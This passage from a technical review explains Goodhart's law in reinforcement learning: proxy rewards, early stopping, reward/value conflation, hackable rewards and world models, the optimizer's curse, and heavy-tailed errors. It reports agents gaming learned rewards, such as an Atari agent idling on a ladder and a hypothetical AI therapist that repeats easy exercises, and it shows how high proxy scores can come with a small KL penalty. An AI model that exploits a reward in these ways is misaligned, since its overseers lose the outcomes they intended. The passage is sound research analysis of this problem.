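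The best policy stays at one corner and then switches abruptly to another. If the predictor's score for the lobby rises slowly from 3, the robot keeps taking the lift until the score passes 10, then switches to the lobby, and its regret jumps from 0 to 7. On a curved peak the planner would have moved away gradually, but here the designers would see no change in behaviour to warn them before the switch.

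### The Goodhart drop

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, this often means that training on a proxy reward raises the true return at first and later lowers it. Karwowski and colleagues attribute the later fall to the edges of the polytope.

Suppose the robot starts in the middle of the triangle, where its true return is 7, and trains on scores of 8.5 for the lift, 9.5 for the ramp and 3 for the lobby. The steepest way up leads away from the lobby and slightly more towards the ramp than the lift. Eventually the robot takes the lift 46% of the time, the ramp 54% and never the lobby, and its true return is 8.92. Training can't go further in this direction, because the lobby's probability can't drop below zero. The score still rises along the edge towards the ramp, so training continues that way, and the true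 return falls to 8.

If the angle is below 90° and training starts inside the polytope, the first stretch always raises the true return, as the gradient argument implies. The path turns each time it meets a new face, and the new direction may lower the true return. Karwowski and colleagues prove that on the path of steepest ascent, the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next. Later stretches therefore point further from the proxy's arrow, and more training brings a greater risk that the true return will fall.

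To find out how often this happens, they generated small problems at random. Some were grids of up to 14 × 14 squares, some with a cliff along one side, and others were trees or networks of up to 512 states. For each problem they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. They then optimised each proxy with increasing force, using two methods, which gave 30,400 data points.

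The true return dropped from its peak in 19.3% of the runs. In further runs on random networks, proxies at a larger angle to the true reward produced larger drops (a correlation of 0.29) and earlier peaks. Drops were also slightly larger with a higher discount factor, but the number of states had no significant effect.

The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers sampled their problems. Random reward functions blended in fixed proportions may differ a lot from the errors of a trained reward model. The figure also leaves out some bad outcomes, because it counts only drops in true return. With the scores 7, 10 and 7, the robot goes straight from the middle of the triangle to the ramp and never reaches the lift, but this isn't counted because its true return rises all the way from 7 to 8.

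### Stopping before the drop

If designers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, they can stop training before the true return could fall. Let φ be the angle between the next step and the proxy's arrow. The angle between the step and the true reward's arrow is then at most φ + θ, and the step can lower the true return only if that angle exceeds 90°. So the step is safe as long as φ is at most 90° − θ, or equivalently cos φ ≥ sin θ.

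The designers can compute cos φ without knowing the true reward. It equals the gain in proxy return per unit of distance, divided by the length of the proxy's projected arrow, R̂. If ηᵢ is the point for the policy πᵢ, the rule of Karwowski and colleagues is to stop at the first i for which:

```
[ Ĵ(πᵢ₊₁) − Ĵ(πᵢ) ] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖  <  sin θ · ‖R̂‖
```

With the scores 8.5, 9.5 and 3, the arrow is 4.95 long and θ is 24°, so the threshold is 2.04. The robot's score rises by 4.95 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by 0.71 along the edge. The rule stops training at the turn, where the true return is 8.92 instead of 8.

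If proxy return rises no faster on each stretch than on the one before, as on the path of steepest ascent, the rule picks whichever policy on the path has the best worst case over all true rewards within θ. But the true reward is seldom the worst one. For example, the scores 10, 8 and 6 lie 14° from the truth and would lead the robot to the lift. If the designers know only that the angle is below 35°, the threshold is 1.62. Proxy return rises by 1.41 per unit of distance along the edge towards the lift, so the rule stops at the turn, where the true return is 9.33, instead of continuing to the lift, where it is 10.

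In the experiments, the rule prevented the drop every time, but stopping early often lost a large share of the true reward. These are the shares lost under one of the two training methods. The other gave similar figures.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a cost-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
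| Random network | 10% | 0.1% |

Losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Early stopping didn't always help, even in runs where the true return would otherwise have dropped. The line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted to those runs crosses zero at a drop of about 0.21, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. For smaller drops, stopping early lost more return on average than the drop would have, though individual runs varied widely around the line. The stopping rule therefore makes sense mainly where a fall in true return would be much worse than a missed gain.

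*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result about limiting the agent's capabilities instead of its training. No matter how little information a proxy carries about the true reward, some proxy improves on the status quo if those capabilities are limited enough.

### Who knows the angle?

If the true angle is larger than the θ designers assume, early stopping may in the worst case do no better than full optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data, or from an expensive check on the true reward, such as expert judgement. They also describe a procedure that obtains a better proxy whenever the stopping rule is met, then resumes training. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy under the true reward if each new proxy comes with a valid upper limit on the angle and those limits shrink to zero.

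A small angle is at least the right thing to look for, because it is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances between reward functions that includes this angle. It proves that, for every distance in the family, the worst-case regret, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the distance.

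Simpler measures can fail this test badly. If all rewards are tiny, a reward function and its negative are close by ordinary distance, yet they rank every pair of policies in reverse. The sizes of ε and δ in the margin argument likewise matter only relative to the margin. In 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, Skalse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between one of their distances and the actual regret, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier measures. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) later used the same family of distances to study rewards inferred from behaviour.

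In a comment on a summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that the approach misses the main problem. He accepts the 2ε argument and concludes that Goodhart's law "is about generalization, not approximation". He argues that in the well-known cases, the proxy was not even roughly right once people began to pursue it. A reward for dead snakes may have tracked the number of wild snakes at first, but it stopped doing so when people started farming snakes.

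One of the paper's contributors replied that a reward for dead snakes would not count as close to the intended reward under their measure, the angle, which gives equal weight to every state and action, including those nobody has tried yet. The two rewards seem close only if we look at how people behaved before the reward for dead snakes existed. This answers the objection about snakes, but it means designers have to know how a proxy performs in situations they may never have seen. The contributor agreed that many of the required quantities are hard to estimate. Another commenter pointed out that, under equal weighting, two rewards can count as close because they agree on a huge number of states that almost never occur, even if they differ on the few that matter.

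Another commenter expected the rule to stop too early to be useful. A game-playing agent that earns points for moving right will at first also fall into more pits, so it would have to stop in case the true goal was to fall into pits. A reply pointed out that a limit on the angle can exclude such contrary goals, and a tighter limit excludes more of them. Still, losses averaging 44% on the cliff grids suggest that the commenter's concern has some merit.

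More recently, Bakshi and Bose have applied a similar idea to the proposals in front of a planner, which avoids weighing every state in the world. They measure the correlation between predicted and true return across those proposals. For the delivery robot's three plans, this equals the cosine of the angle in the table, so 24° corresponds to a correlation of 0.91. The designers choose a figure σ for how widely the errors vary across the proposals, and the planner uses it to limit how far it shifts weight towards the top scores. The planner then does no worse than picking a proposal at random if the correlation is at least √(1 − σ²/s²), where s is the standard deviation of the scores. If σ is 60% of s, the correlation has to be at least 0.8. The planner can check from its own weights that it has stayed within the limit, but it can't check σ, which has to come from someone who knows the true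 returns of comparable proposals.

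## When does a small distortion reverse what the planner pursues?

A distortion is harmless if it is small compared with the differences in reward between plans. But designers usually look at a table of rewards or an average prediction error, where a distortion larger than those differences can still look small.

### A means rewarded as an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states, which can describe a delivery robot that works forever. In the depot, the robot earns 0 per step and has a 1% chance on each step of receiving a parcel. Carrying the parcel earns −1, and handing it over earns 100 and sends the robot back to the depot. The robot can refuse parcels or keep carrying one indefinitely. The paper calls carrying the instrumental goal, a means to an end, and the handover the terminal goal, an end in itself.

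The robot should earn the highest average reward per step. If it accepts every parcel and hands each one over immediately, a round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the depot. The robot earns 99 per round, so its average is 99/102, or about 0.97 per step. Refusing all parcels earns 0. Carrying one forever earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible average.

Suppose the predictor predicts a reward of m for carrying, instead of the true −1, and gets the other rewards right. Delivering at once scores (m + 100)/102 and carrying forever scores m, so carrying forever scores higher when m is above 100/101, or about 0.99.

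| Reward for carrying | Score for delivering | Score for carrying forever | True average of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.971 | −1 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.989 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 1 | −1 |

Raising the reward from −1 to 0.9 changes nothing. Raising it by another 0.1 makes the robot carry its first parcel forever.

The robot's regret is 1.97, which is within the limit from the margin argument. The predictor inflates each step's reward by at most 2, so it inflates any policy's average by at most 2, and the robot's regret can't exceed that. But the best and worst policies are only 1.97 apart, so the limit doesn't rule out even the worst policy. An inflation of 2 is small beside the 100 for a handover, but the robot can collect the inflated reward on every step. It can earn the 100 only about once in 102 steps, which adds less than 1 to its average.

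This is consistent with the earlier result that a small angle between reward functions guarantees a small regret, because the angle here is large under Karwowski and colleagues' projection. The projection takes account of how often the robot can take each action in each state, and it puts the true reward and the faulty one about 90° apart. They are only about 1° apart if we describe a policy just by the share of time it spends in each state. The projection removes most of the 100, because no policy can do much to earn it more often. Even the harmless version, with 0.9 for carrying, is 85° from the true reward.

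A planner that looks only 20 steps ahead makes the same mistake by postponing the handover. Suppose it has a parcel, and each step of carrying it scores 1. Handing the parcel over at once scores about 117 over the 20 steps, including the chance of another delivery. Carrying it for 19 steps and handing it over on the last scores 119. The planner takes the first step of that plan, then plans again and once more leaves the handover until last.

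### How little conflation is enough

The error in this example has a common cause. A state's value is the reward the robot can expect from there onwards, compared with earning its long-run average on every step. If we set the depot's value to 0, carrying a parcel has a value of 97 and handing it over 99. Carrying has a low reward but a high value because a handover comes next.

Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value if, apart from a shift and a positive rescaling, it equals

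```
(1 − β) r + β V*
```

where r is the true reward, V\* is the value under the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation, above 0 and at most 1. In the robot's case, β = 2% gives carrying a reward of 0.96, and the robot still delivers. At 2.1% the reward is 1.06, and the robot carries its parcel forever.

Their first theorem shows that, for any minimum degree of conflation, the policy that scores best on the proxy has a true average of −1 once the handover reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the depot is small enough. If the degree is at least β, a chance below β/3 and a reward above 9/β² are sufficient. These thresholds are 3.3% and 900 for β = 10%, and 0.33% and 90,000 for β = 1%.

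By the theorem, any degree of conflation, however slight, does harm in some environment, which can depend on the degree. The same degree may be harmless in other environments, as 2% is in the robot's. A slight degree of conflation can also be a large error in absolute terms. With β = 10% and a handover reward of 900, the proxy adds more than 80 to the reward for carrying.

Potential-based shaping with the same values would be safe here. Without discounting, it would reward the robot for picking up the parcel but not for continuing to hold it, whereas the conflated reward gives credit again on every step the robot holds the parcel.

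### Learning the distortion from people's choices

A reward model can learn this error from correct data. The standard method for training one on people's choices between pairs of clips assumes that people compare the total reward earned within each clip, and fits a reward function that makes their choices likely.

People also care about where a clip ends. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a robot on a grid that earns a reward only when it reaches a treasure. Two clips that stop short of the treasure have the same total reward, so the standard method predicts that people will be indifferent between them. A person would probably choose the clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure.

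Marklund and colleagues model such a person as adding the value of the last state to the reward earned on the way. Suppose two clips are one step long and start in the same state. Both earn the same reward at the start, so the choice depends only on the difference in value between their end states. The standard method attributes the choice to a difference in reward between those states. With unlimited data and enough comparisons to connect all the states, the fitted reward therefore equals V\* plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

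The delivery robot would learn rewards of 0, 97 and 99. Carrying forever would score 97 per step, compared with 1.9 for delivering. The paper proves that when the robot has a 1% chance of leaving the depot, this failure occurs whenever the handover is worth more than about 1.01. The proof covers only one-step clips. For longer clips, the paper predicts that the fitted reward will be some mixture of reward and value, and that severe failures will still occur.

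The outcome depends on what people judge. If they instead judged each action by how far it falls short of the best one, a quantity called the advantage, the robot would learn a reward of 0 for accepting parcels and handing them over, −0.97 for refusing them and −1.97 for continuing to carry one. The best policy would not change. Marklund and colleagues attribute this observation to Knox and colleagues (2024), who nevertheless found that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

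Some evidence comes from video games. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to fetch a key, but the trained agent stopped at the top rung and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, another agent moved back and forth below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him. Marklund and colleagues explain the ladder case as conflation, and it fits their example well. Finishing the level ends the game, so the agent can't collect that reward repeatedly, but it can stand on the ladder indefinitely. They call the *Private Eye* case similar, but that agent sometimes jumped and missed. They take this as a sign that the learned reward function also rewarded almost catching the suspect, which they count as a separate problem from conflation.

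They expect trouble wherever an agent can't often revisit states with high reward but can remain in states with high value and low reward. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If the therapist earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, and nothing more once the patient is cured, it earns the most by repeating the one-minute exercise and never moving on to longer ones. Their theorem applies only to the three-state example, so it doesn't cover the therapist or the games. They also say that their exact definition of conflation is probably too narrow for real reward functions.

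### Errors that add up over the horizon

The robot's mistake depended on being able to collect a small error repeatedly. As noted earlier, an error of at most ε per step can add up to at most ε/(1 − γ) in the discounted total. That limit rises from 20ε at γ = 0.95 to 1,000ε at γ = 0.999.

A small error per step can change the planner's choice when the horizon is long, because the error accumulates while the true margin between plans may not grow. Suppose one plan earns 10 immediately and nothing afterwards. Another earns 8 immediately and then leaves the robot in a corridor that earns nothing, but which the predictor overrates by 0.05 per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the second plan's predicted return is about 9, so the planner chooses the first. At γ = 0.99 it is about 13, so the planner chooses the second. The choice changes when the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), passes 41.

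Errors in the world model can grow faster. The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 while studying exploration. It compares the true value of a policy with the value that a faulty model predicts for the same policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's reward is off by at most ε, and it puts at most a share d of the probability on the wrong next states. In the form that Lobel and Parr (2024) give in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, the lemma then says:

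```
|V − V̂|  ≤  ε/(1 − γ)  +  γd/(1 − γ)²
```

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared because errors add up over future steps. The values of two states can differ by as much as 1/(1 − γ), so assigning a share d of the probability to the wrong states once can cause a value error of γd/(1 − γ). The same mistake can occur at every step, which multiplies the error by another 1/(1 − γ).

The lemma overstates the error when the horizon is long, because it counts a new share d at every step even after the model has misplaced all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the probability that the model and the world still assign to the same states. At least 1 − d of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1 − d)ᵗ is left. With d = 1%, the overlap is still at least half after 68 steps. Adding up what has gone missing gives a smaller limit:

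```
|V − V̂|  ≤  1/(1 − γ)  −  (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − d))
```

With correct rewards and d = 1%, the two limits compare as follows:

| γ | Largest possible return | Simulation lemma | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

No general limit can be lower than this one, because a simple case reaches it exactly. Suppose a lift works forever and earns the robot 1 per step, but the world model predicts a 1% chance per step that the lift breaks down for good. At γ = 0.99 the lift is worth 100, but the model predicts about 50. If the model correctly predicts that staying with a slower ramp is worth 60, the robot takes the ramp and loses 40.

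By the margin argument, a robot that acts on the model can lose up to twice the limit. Over a fixed 20 steps without discounting, the tight limit on the prediction error is 1.8 out of a possible 20, so a short rollout protects the planner somewhat. (It then needs an estimate of what happens after the last step, which brings its own errors.)

### Low average error, high regret

The simulation lemma assumes that the model's error is small for every action in every state. Designers usually measure the average error over data, which is a much weaker check. Suppose 1 in 1,000 recorded deliveries ended in the lobby, and the predictor overrates lobby deliveries by 8 but is otherwise correct. Its average error on the records is then only 0.008. The original delivery robot has true returns of 10 for the lift, 8 for the ramp and 3 for the lobby. With this predictor, it would still leave every parcel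 in the lobby and lose 7 each time.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. The lobby example shows how both can be true. The lobby's score must rise by at least 7 to match the lift's. If 1 record in 1,000 comes from the lobby, that rise adds at least 0.007 to the average error, so an average error below 0.007 would keep the robot out of the lobby. If only 1 record in a million came from the lobby, the error would have to be below 0.000007. Fluri and colleagues find similar problems when training penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy, as is common when companies train language models on human feedback.

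### Reward functions that never reverse an order

A designer might hope to avoid measuring errors altogether by finding a proxy that never ranks two policies the wrong way round. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

```
J₁(π) < J₁(π′)    and    J₂(π) > J₂(π′)
```

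Otherwise the pair is unhackable, which means the proxy may score two policies equally when one is better, but it never scores the worse one higher.

In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen creates ties but no reversals. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. A proxy can also be hackable if it ignores differences in the rooms' importance. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 reverses nothing. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5, more than cleaning the kitchen.

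These examples are safe only because the robot either always or never cleans each room. Under the proxy that leaves out the kitchen, cleaning the attic on 60% of days scores 0.6, which is also its true value. Cleaning the kitchen every day scores 0 but has a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks the two options in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. They prove that if the set of policies contains an open region, meaning that every action probability can move a little in any direction, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same return. Return is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Unless two such functions increase in the same direction or one of them is constant, some small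 change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

The result still holds if we consider only good policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain an open region. For example, a predictor might score the original robot's lift, ramp and lobby at 10, 8 and 6. A policy that takes the ramp 3% of the time and the lift otherwise is truly worth 9.94, and one that uses the lobby 1% of the time and the lift otherwise is worth 9.93. The predictor scores them at 9.94 and 9.96, which reverses their order. Still, a planner that picks the highest-scoring policy takes the lift every time and loses nothing.

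For a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite problem, Skalse and colleagues prove that the true reward always has a useful unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently. They gradually change the reward and stop when two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. A later paper, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), found that this proof also needs the points describing the policies' action frequencies not to all lie on one line. Two points always lie on one line, so with two policies a proxy can only preserve their order, reverse it or tie them.

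### World models that reverse an order

The 2026 paper addresses the same question for world models. It calls two models exploitable if, with the same reward function, one gives policy π a higher return than π′ and the other gives π a lower return than π′. If one model is the real world, a planner using the other would prefer the worse policy.

The proof for rewards doesn't carry over directly, because a policy's return scales with the rewards but not with the transition probabilities. An error early in a rollout affects which errors can occur later. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore treats return as a function of the policy's action probabilities and compares its slope under the two models. If the slopes point in different directions at some policy, a small change to that policy can raise one return and lower the other, so the policies before and after the change form a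 reversed pair. The paper proves that if the slopes point the same way throughout an open region, the models rank all policies identically.

On any policy set that contains an open region, a pair of world models is exploitable unless the two rank every policy identically or one of them gives all the policies the same return. As with rewards, considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent exploitability. The proof also covers reward functions, so the earlier theorem is a special case.

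The guarantee for finite policy sets fails for world models. The paper's counterexample has two rooms, with one rewarded action in each, and a robot that is equally likely to start in either. One policy always takes the rewarded action and earns 1 per step, whichever room it goes to next. Another never takes it and earns 0. A third takes the rewarded action in only one of the rooms, so its return is always between the other two. Every possible world model ranks these three policies the same way, so no model can rank them differently without reversing a pair. This also makes the failure less worrying, because no model could lead a planner to choose wrongly among the three. The paper does not establish which finite sets do have a useful, unexploitable pair of models.

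### How large must a reversal be to matter?

A single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the two policies differ by 0.01 and no planner would ever choose either. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and note that it also counts policies with high true reward and a low proxy score, which an agent is unlikely to discover. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. They stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who optimised hand-built proxies and saw hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

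One response is to compare fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls the definition particularly strict, and applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the current proxy. This is the relevant comparison when deciding whether to replace the reference policy with the other, but it guarantees nothing about any third policy.

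Another is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* sets a tolerance τ and counts a reversal only if the two models disagree by more than τ in each direction. It then derives a safe horizon from Lobel and Parr's limit. Let B be the largest possible error in any policy's predicted return. In a reversed pair, the gap under one model plus the opposite gap under the other can't exceed 2B. If both gaps were larger than τ, their sum would be larger than 2τ, so no such reversal is possible when B is at most τ. With rewards between 0 and 1, this holds whenever the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most:

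```
H = [ (1 + τ) + √( (1 − τ)² + 4τ/d ) ] / 2
```

For τ = 1 and d = 1%, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11, which corresponds to γ of about 0.91. At γ = 0.99 with the same tolerance, the model could misplace only about 0.01% of the probability at each step. A rougher rule is to keep the horizon below √(τ/d), which is 10 in the first example.

The relaxed definition ignores a reversal if the difference in score is small, even if the true loss is large, but a planner acts on any difference in score. Suppose a faulty world model predicts 10 for the lift and 10.5 for the lobby, which are truly worth 10 and 3. With a tolerance of 1, the pair doesn't count as a reversal, but the robot goes to the lobby and loses 7. Something similar happened with rewards when the robot that carried its parcel forever lost 1.97 over a difference in score of 0.01.

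Skalse and colleagues suggested a relaxation that handles this better by counting a reversal whenever the *true* returns differ by more than the tolerance. If no such reversal exists, a planner that picks the top score can lose at most τ, provided it breaks ties correctly. The argument behind the safe horizon still works, but now requires B ≤ τ/2. With τ = 1 and d = 1%, the guaranteed horizon falls from 11 to about 7.8.

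Real models may do much better than these limits. For small three-state problems at γ = 0.9, where no return can exceed 10, the 2026 paper compares the tolerance its theorem requires with the largest mutual disagreement it found. The figures were 8.79 and 0.66 for one exploitable pair, and 8.52 and 4.35 for another. A third pair of models ranked all the tested policies identically, but the theorem guaranteed only that their disagreement was at most 5.58. These pairs were chosen as illustrations, so the figures don't show how large reversals usually are. Like the margin argument, the theorem needs a limit on the largest error, here d, that holds even in untested situations.

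## Why does harder search make a distorted score more dangerous?

The margin argument depends on the largest error among all the plans a planner might choose. A planner that searches harder evaluates more plans, or puts more weight on the top-scoring ones, so it is more likely to choose a plan with a large error. Harder search nearly always raises the chosen plan's predicted return, but whether it also raises the true return depends on how the errors are distributed.

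### The optimizer's curse

A predictor can be free of bias and still overrate the plan that the planner chooses. Suppose the error on each plan is random and averages zero. Let p\* be the best plan and p̂ the plan with the highest score, which depends on the errors. Writing E for the average over the errors:

```
E[Ĵ(p̂)]  ≥  E[Ĵ(p*)]  =  J(p*)  ≥  E[J(p̂)]
```

The planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted return, so that prediction is at least as high as the one for p\*, the plan with the highest true return. The error on p\* averages zero, so its predicted return equals its true return on average, and no plan has a higher true return than p\*. On average, then, the chosen plan's predicted return is higher than its true return, unless the errors never affect which plan ranks first.

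*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect in the context of decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several alternatives and rank them. The paper's *Correction* (2007) gives simulated results for three alternatives with evenly spaced true values and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. If all three are equally good, the highest estimate exceeds that alternative's true value by 0.85 on average. With a gap of 1 between neighbouring true values, the average excess is 0.54 and the best alternative ranks first 73% of the time. With a gap of 3, the excess falls to 0.07 and the best alternative ranks first 98% of the time.

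Suppose the delivery robot draws 100 proposals whose true returns follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predictor adds an independent error from the same distribution to each return, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan scores about 3.5.

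The plan that the robot carries out scores 3.5, but its true return is only about 1.8. The score is the sum of true return and error, which have the same distribution, so we should expect each to supply half of it. The error averages zero over the 100 plans but is about 1.8 for the one that the robot carries out.

| Proposals | Winner's score | Winner's true return | Best true return available |
|---|---|---|---|
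| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

More search still raises the true return here, but slowly, because the largest of N normal draws grows only like √(2 log N). Going from 100 proposals to 10,000 adds 0.95 to the true return and twice that to the score, so the score overestimates the true return by more. Regret also grows, from 0.73 to 1.13.

### Correcting the forecast

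If the errors are larger than the differences in true return, the error makes up more than half of a high score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When true return and error are normal and independent, and the error averages zero, the expected true return of a plan with a given score is:

```
E[J | Ĵ]  =  m + (Ĵ − m) · Var(J) / (Var(J) + Var(e))
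```

Here m is the average true return, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, the fraction would be 1/10. The best-scoring of 100 plans would score about 7.9 but have a true return of about 0.8.

The rule also corrects the forecast. In the first example, the robot should move every score halfway towards the mean, which turns 3.5 into 1.8. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustments of this kind, which they call "disciplined skepticism". But someone has to supply the fraction, because the robot can calculate from the scores that their total variance is 2, but not how much of it is error.

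Moving every score by the same fraction is a positive rescaling plus a shift, so the robot carries out the same plan but predicts a lower reward for it.

The correction does matter when the robot has an alternative whose value it knows. If a familiar route is certain to earn 2.5, the robot should prefer it to a plan that scores 3.5 but will probably earn 1.8. The correction also matters when some predictions are noisier than others. Suppose true returns have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One plan scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 1. Their corrected scores are 0.75 and 1, so the robot should switch to the second plan.

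### Plans unlike the training data

So far we have assumed that the prediction errors come from one fixed distribution, however many plans the planner considers. But a wider search can also reach plans unlike any in the predictor's training data, and its errors on those plans are larger.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats these as separate mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. It follows a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the regressional case, the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. The optimizer's curse belongs here, and the paper considers this the easiest case to beat, using Bayesian correction. In the extremal case, optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held. The paper compares the difference to that between interpolation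 and extrapolation, and warns that the extremal case is harder to anticipate. (The remaining cases are causal, where changing the proxy doesn't change the goal, and adversarial, where somebody games the proxy.)

The robot's choice of speed can illustrate the extremal case. Suppose its true return at x metres per second is 4x − x², which peaks at 2 metres per second. All the training trips were at speeds between 0 and 1, where a straight line fits the data well. The best-fitting line is 3x + 0.17, and on the training trips it is never wrong by more than 0.17. The line keeps rising, so the planner picks the fastest speed it considers:

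| Fastest speed considered | Score | True return | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.17 | 3 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 6.17 | 4 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 9.17 | 3 | 6.17 |
| 5 | 15.17 | −5 | 20.17 |

Widening the search helps at first and then does harm. Shrinking the scores would not have prevented this. Over the training trips, the errors of a least-squares line average zero and are uncorrelated with its scores, so the data give no reason to shrink them.

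If the robot sped up gradually and retrained after each trip, it would discover that return falls just above a speed of 2. But a planner can choose 5 when the robot has never driven faster than 1, and a single trip at 5 may do irreversible damage.

When the inputs are richer than a single speed, almost everything a planner could aim for lies outside the training data. Researchers have adjusted images pixel by pixel to get the highest possible "dog" score from an image classifier. The resulting images aren't pictures of dogs, though they may look more like a Dalmatian than random noise does. The harm from a planner doing the same would depend on how close its highest-scoring outcomes are to good ones, and a better reward model might bring them close enough.

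### The tails of the error

Even if a planner draws all its proposals from one source, it finds rarer ones as it draws more. The highest-scoring proposals it finds depend on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly the probability of very large values falls.

Suppose a plan's score is its true return plus an error, where the two are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a plan scores 10, the most likely combination is a true return of 5 and an error of 5. The probability density of each is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so the joint density is proportional to e^(−25) for that combination, compared with e^(−50) for a true return of 0 and an error of 10.

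Suppose instead that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for large x. An error above 10 then has a probability of 1 in 1,000, while a true return above 5 together with an error above 5 has a probability of about 1 in 440 million. So nearly every plan that scores 10 has an ordinary true return and a very large error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into theorems. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. In one of their models, a system picks at random among all options whose score exceeds a threshold, and the threshold rises without limit. They assume that the error is independent of the true return, and prove two results:

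- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true return, the average true return of the chosen options falls back to the average over all options. Extreme selection then achieves no more than picking at random, which the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart.
- If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the true return has no upper limit, the average true return of the chosen options rises without limit.

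*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) concludes that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

A common safeguard is to penalise a language model during training for moving away from the original model, and the tails also determine whether this works. The change is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become.

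Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while keeping its KL divergence from that model arbitrarily small. For example, suppose scores exceed x with probability 1/x³, so one output in a billion scores above 1,000. Raising the combined probability of those outputs to 1% adds more than 10 to the average score, at a divergence of only about 0.15. Raising the probability of outputs that score above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds more than 10, at a divergence of about 0.0003. The model behaves as before almost all the time, so if the true return is light-tailed, the average true return barely changes. If scores were normally distributed, raising the probability of scores above 1,000 to 1% would require a divergence of about 5,000.

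These policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely raise both the score and the divergence, in which case the true return may still improve.

### When light tails are not enough

The guarantees of good outcomes all require the errors to be independent of true return, and the paper gives an example of how they fail otherwise. Suppose true returns are normal with standard deviation 1. The predictor is exactly right about plans with a true return above 1 or below −1, and adds a normal error with standard deviation 2 to all the others. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true return.

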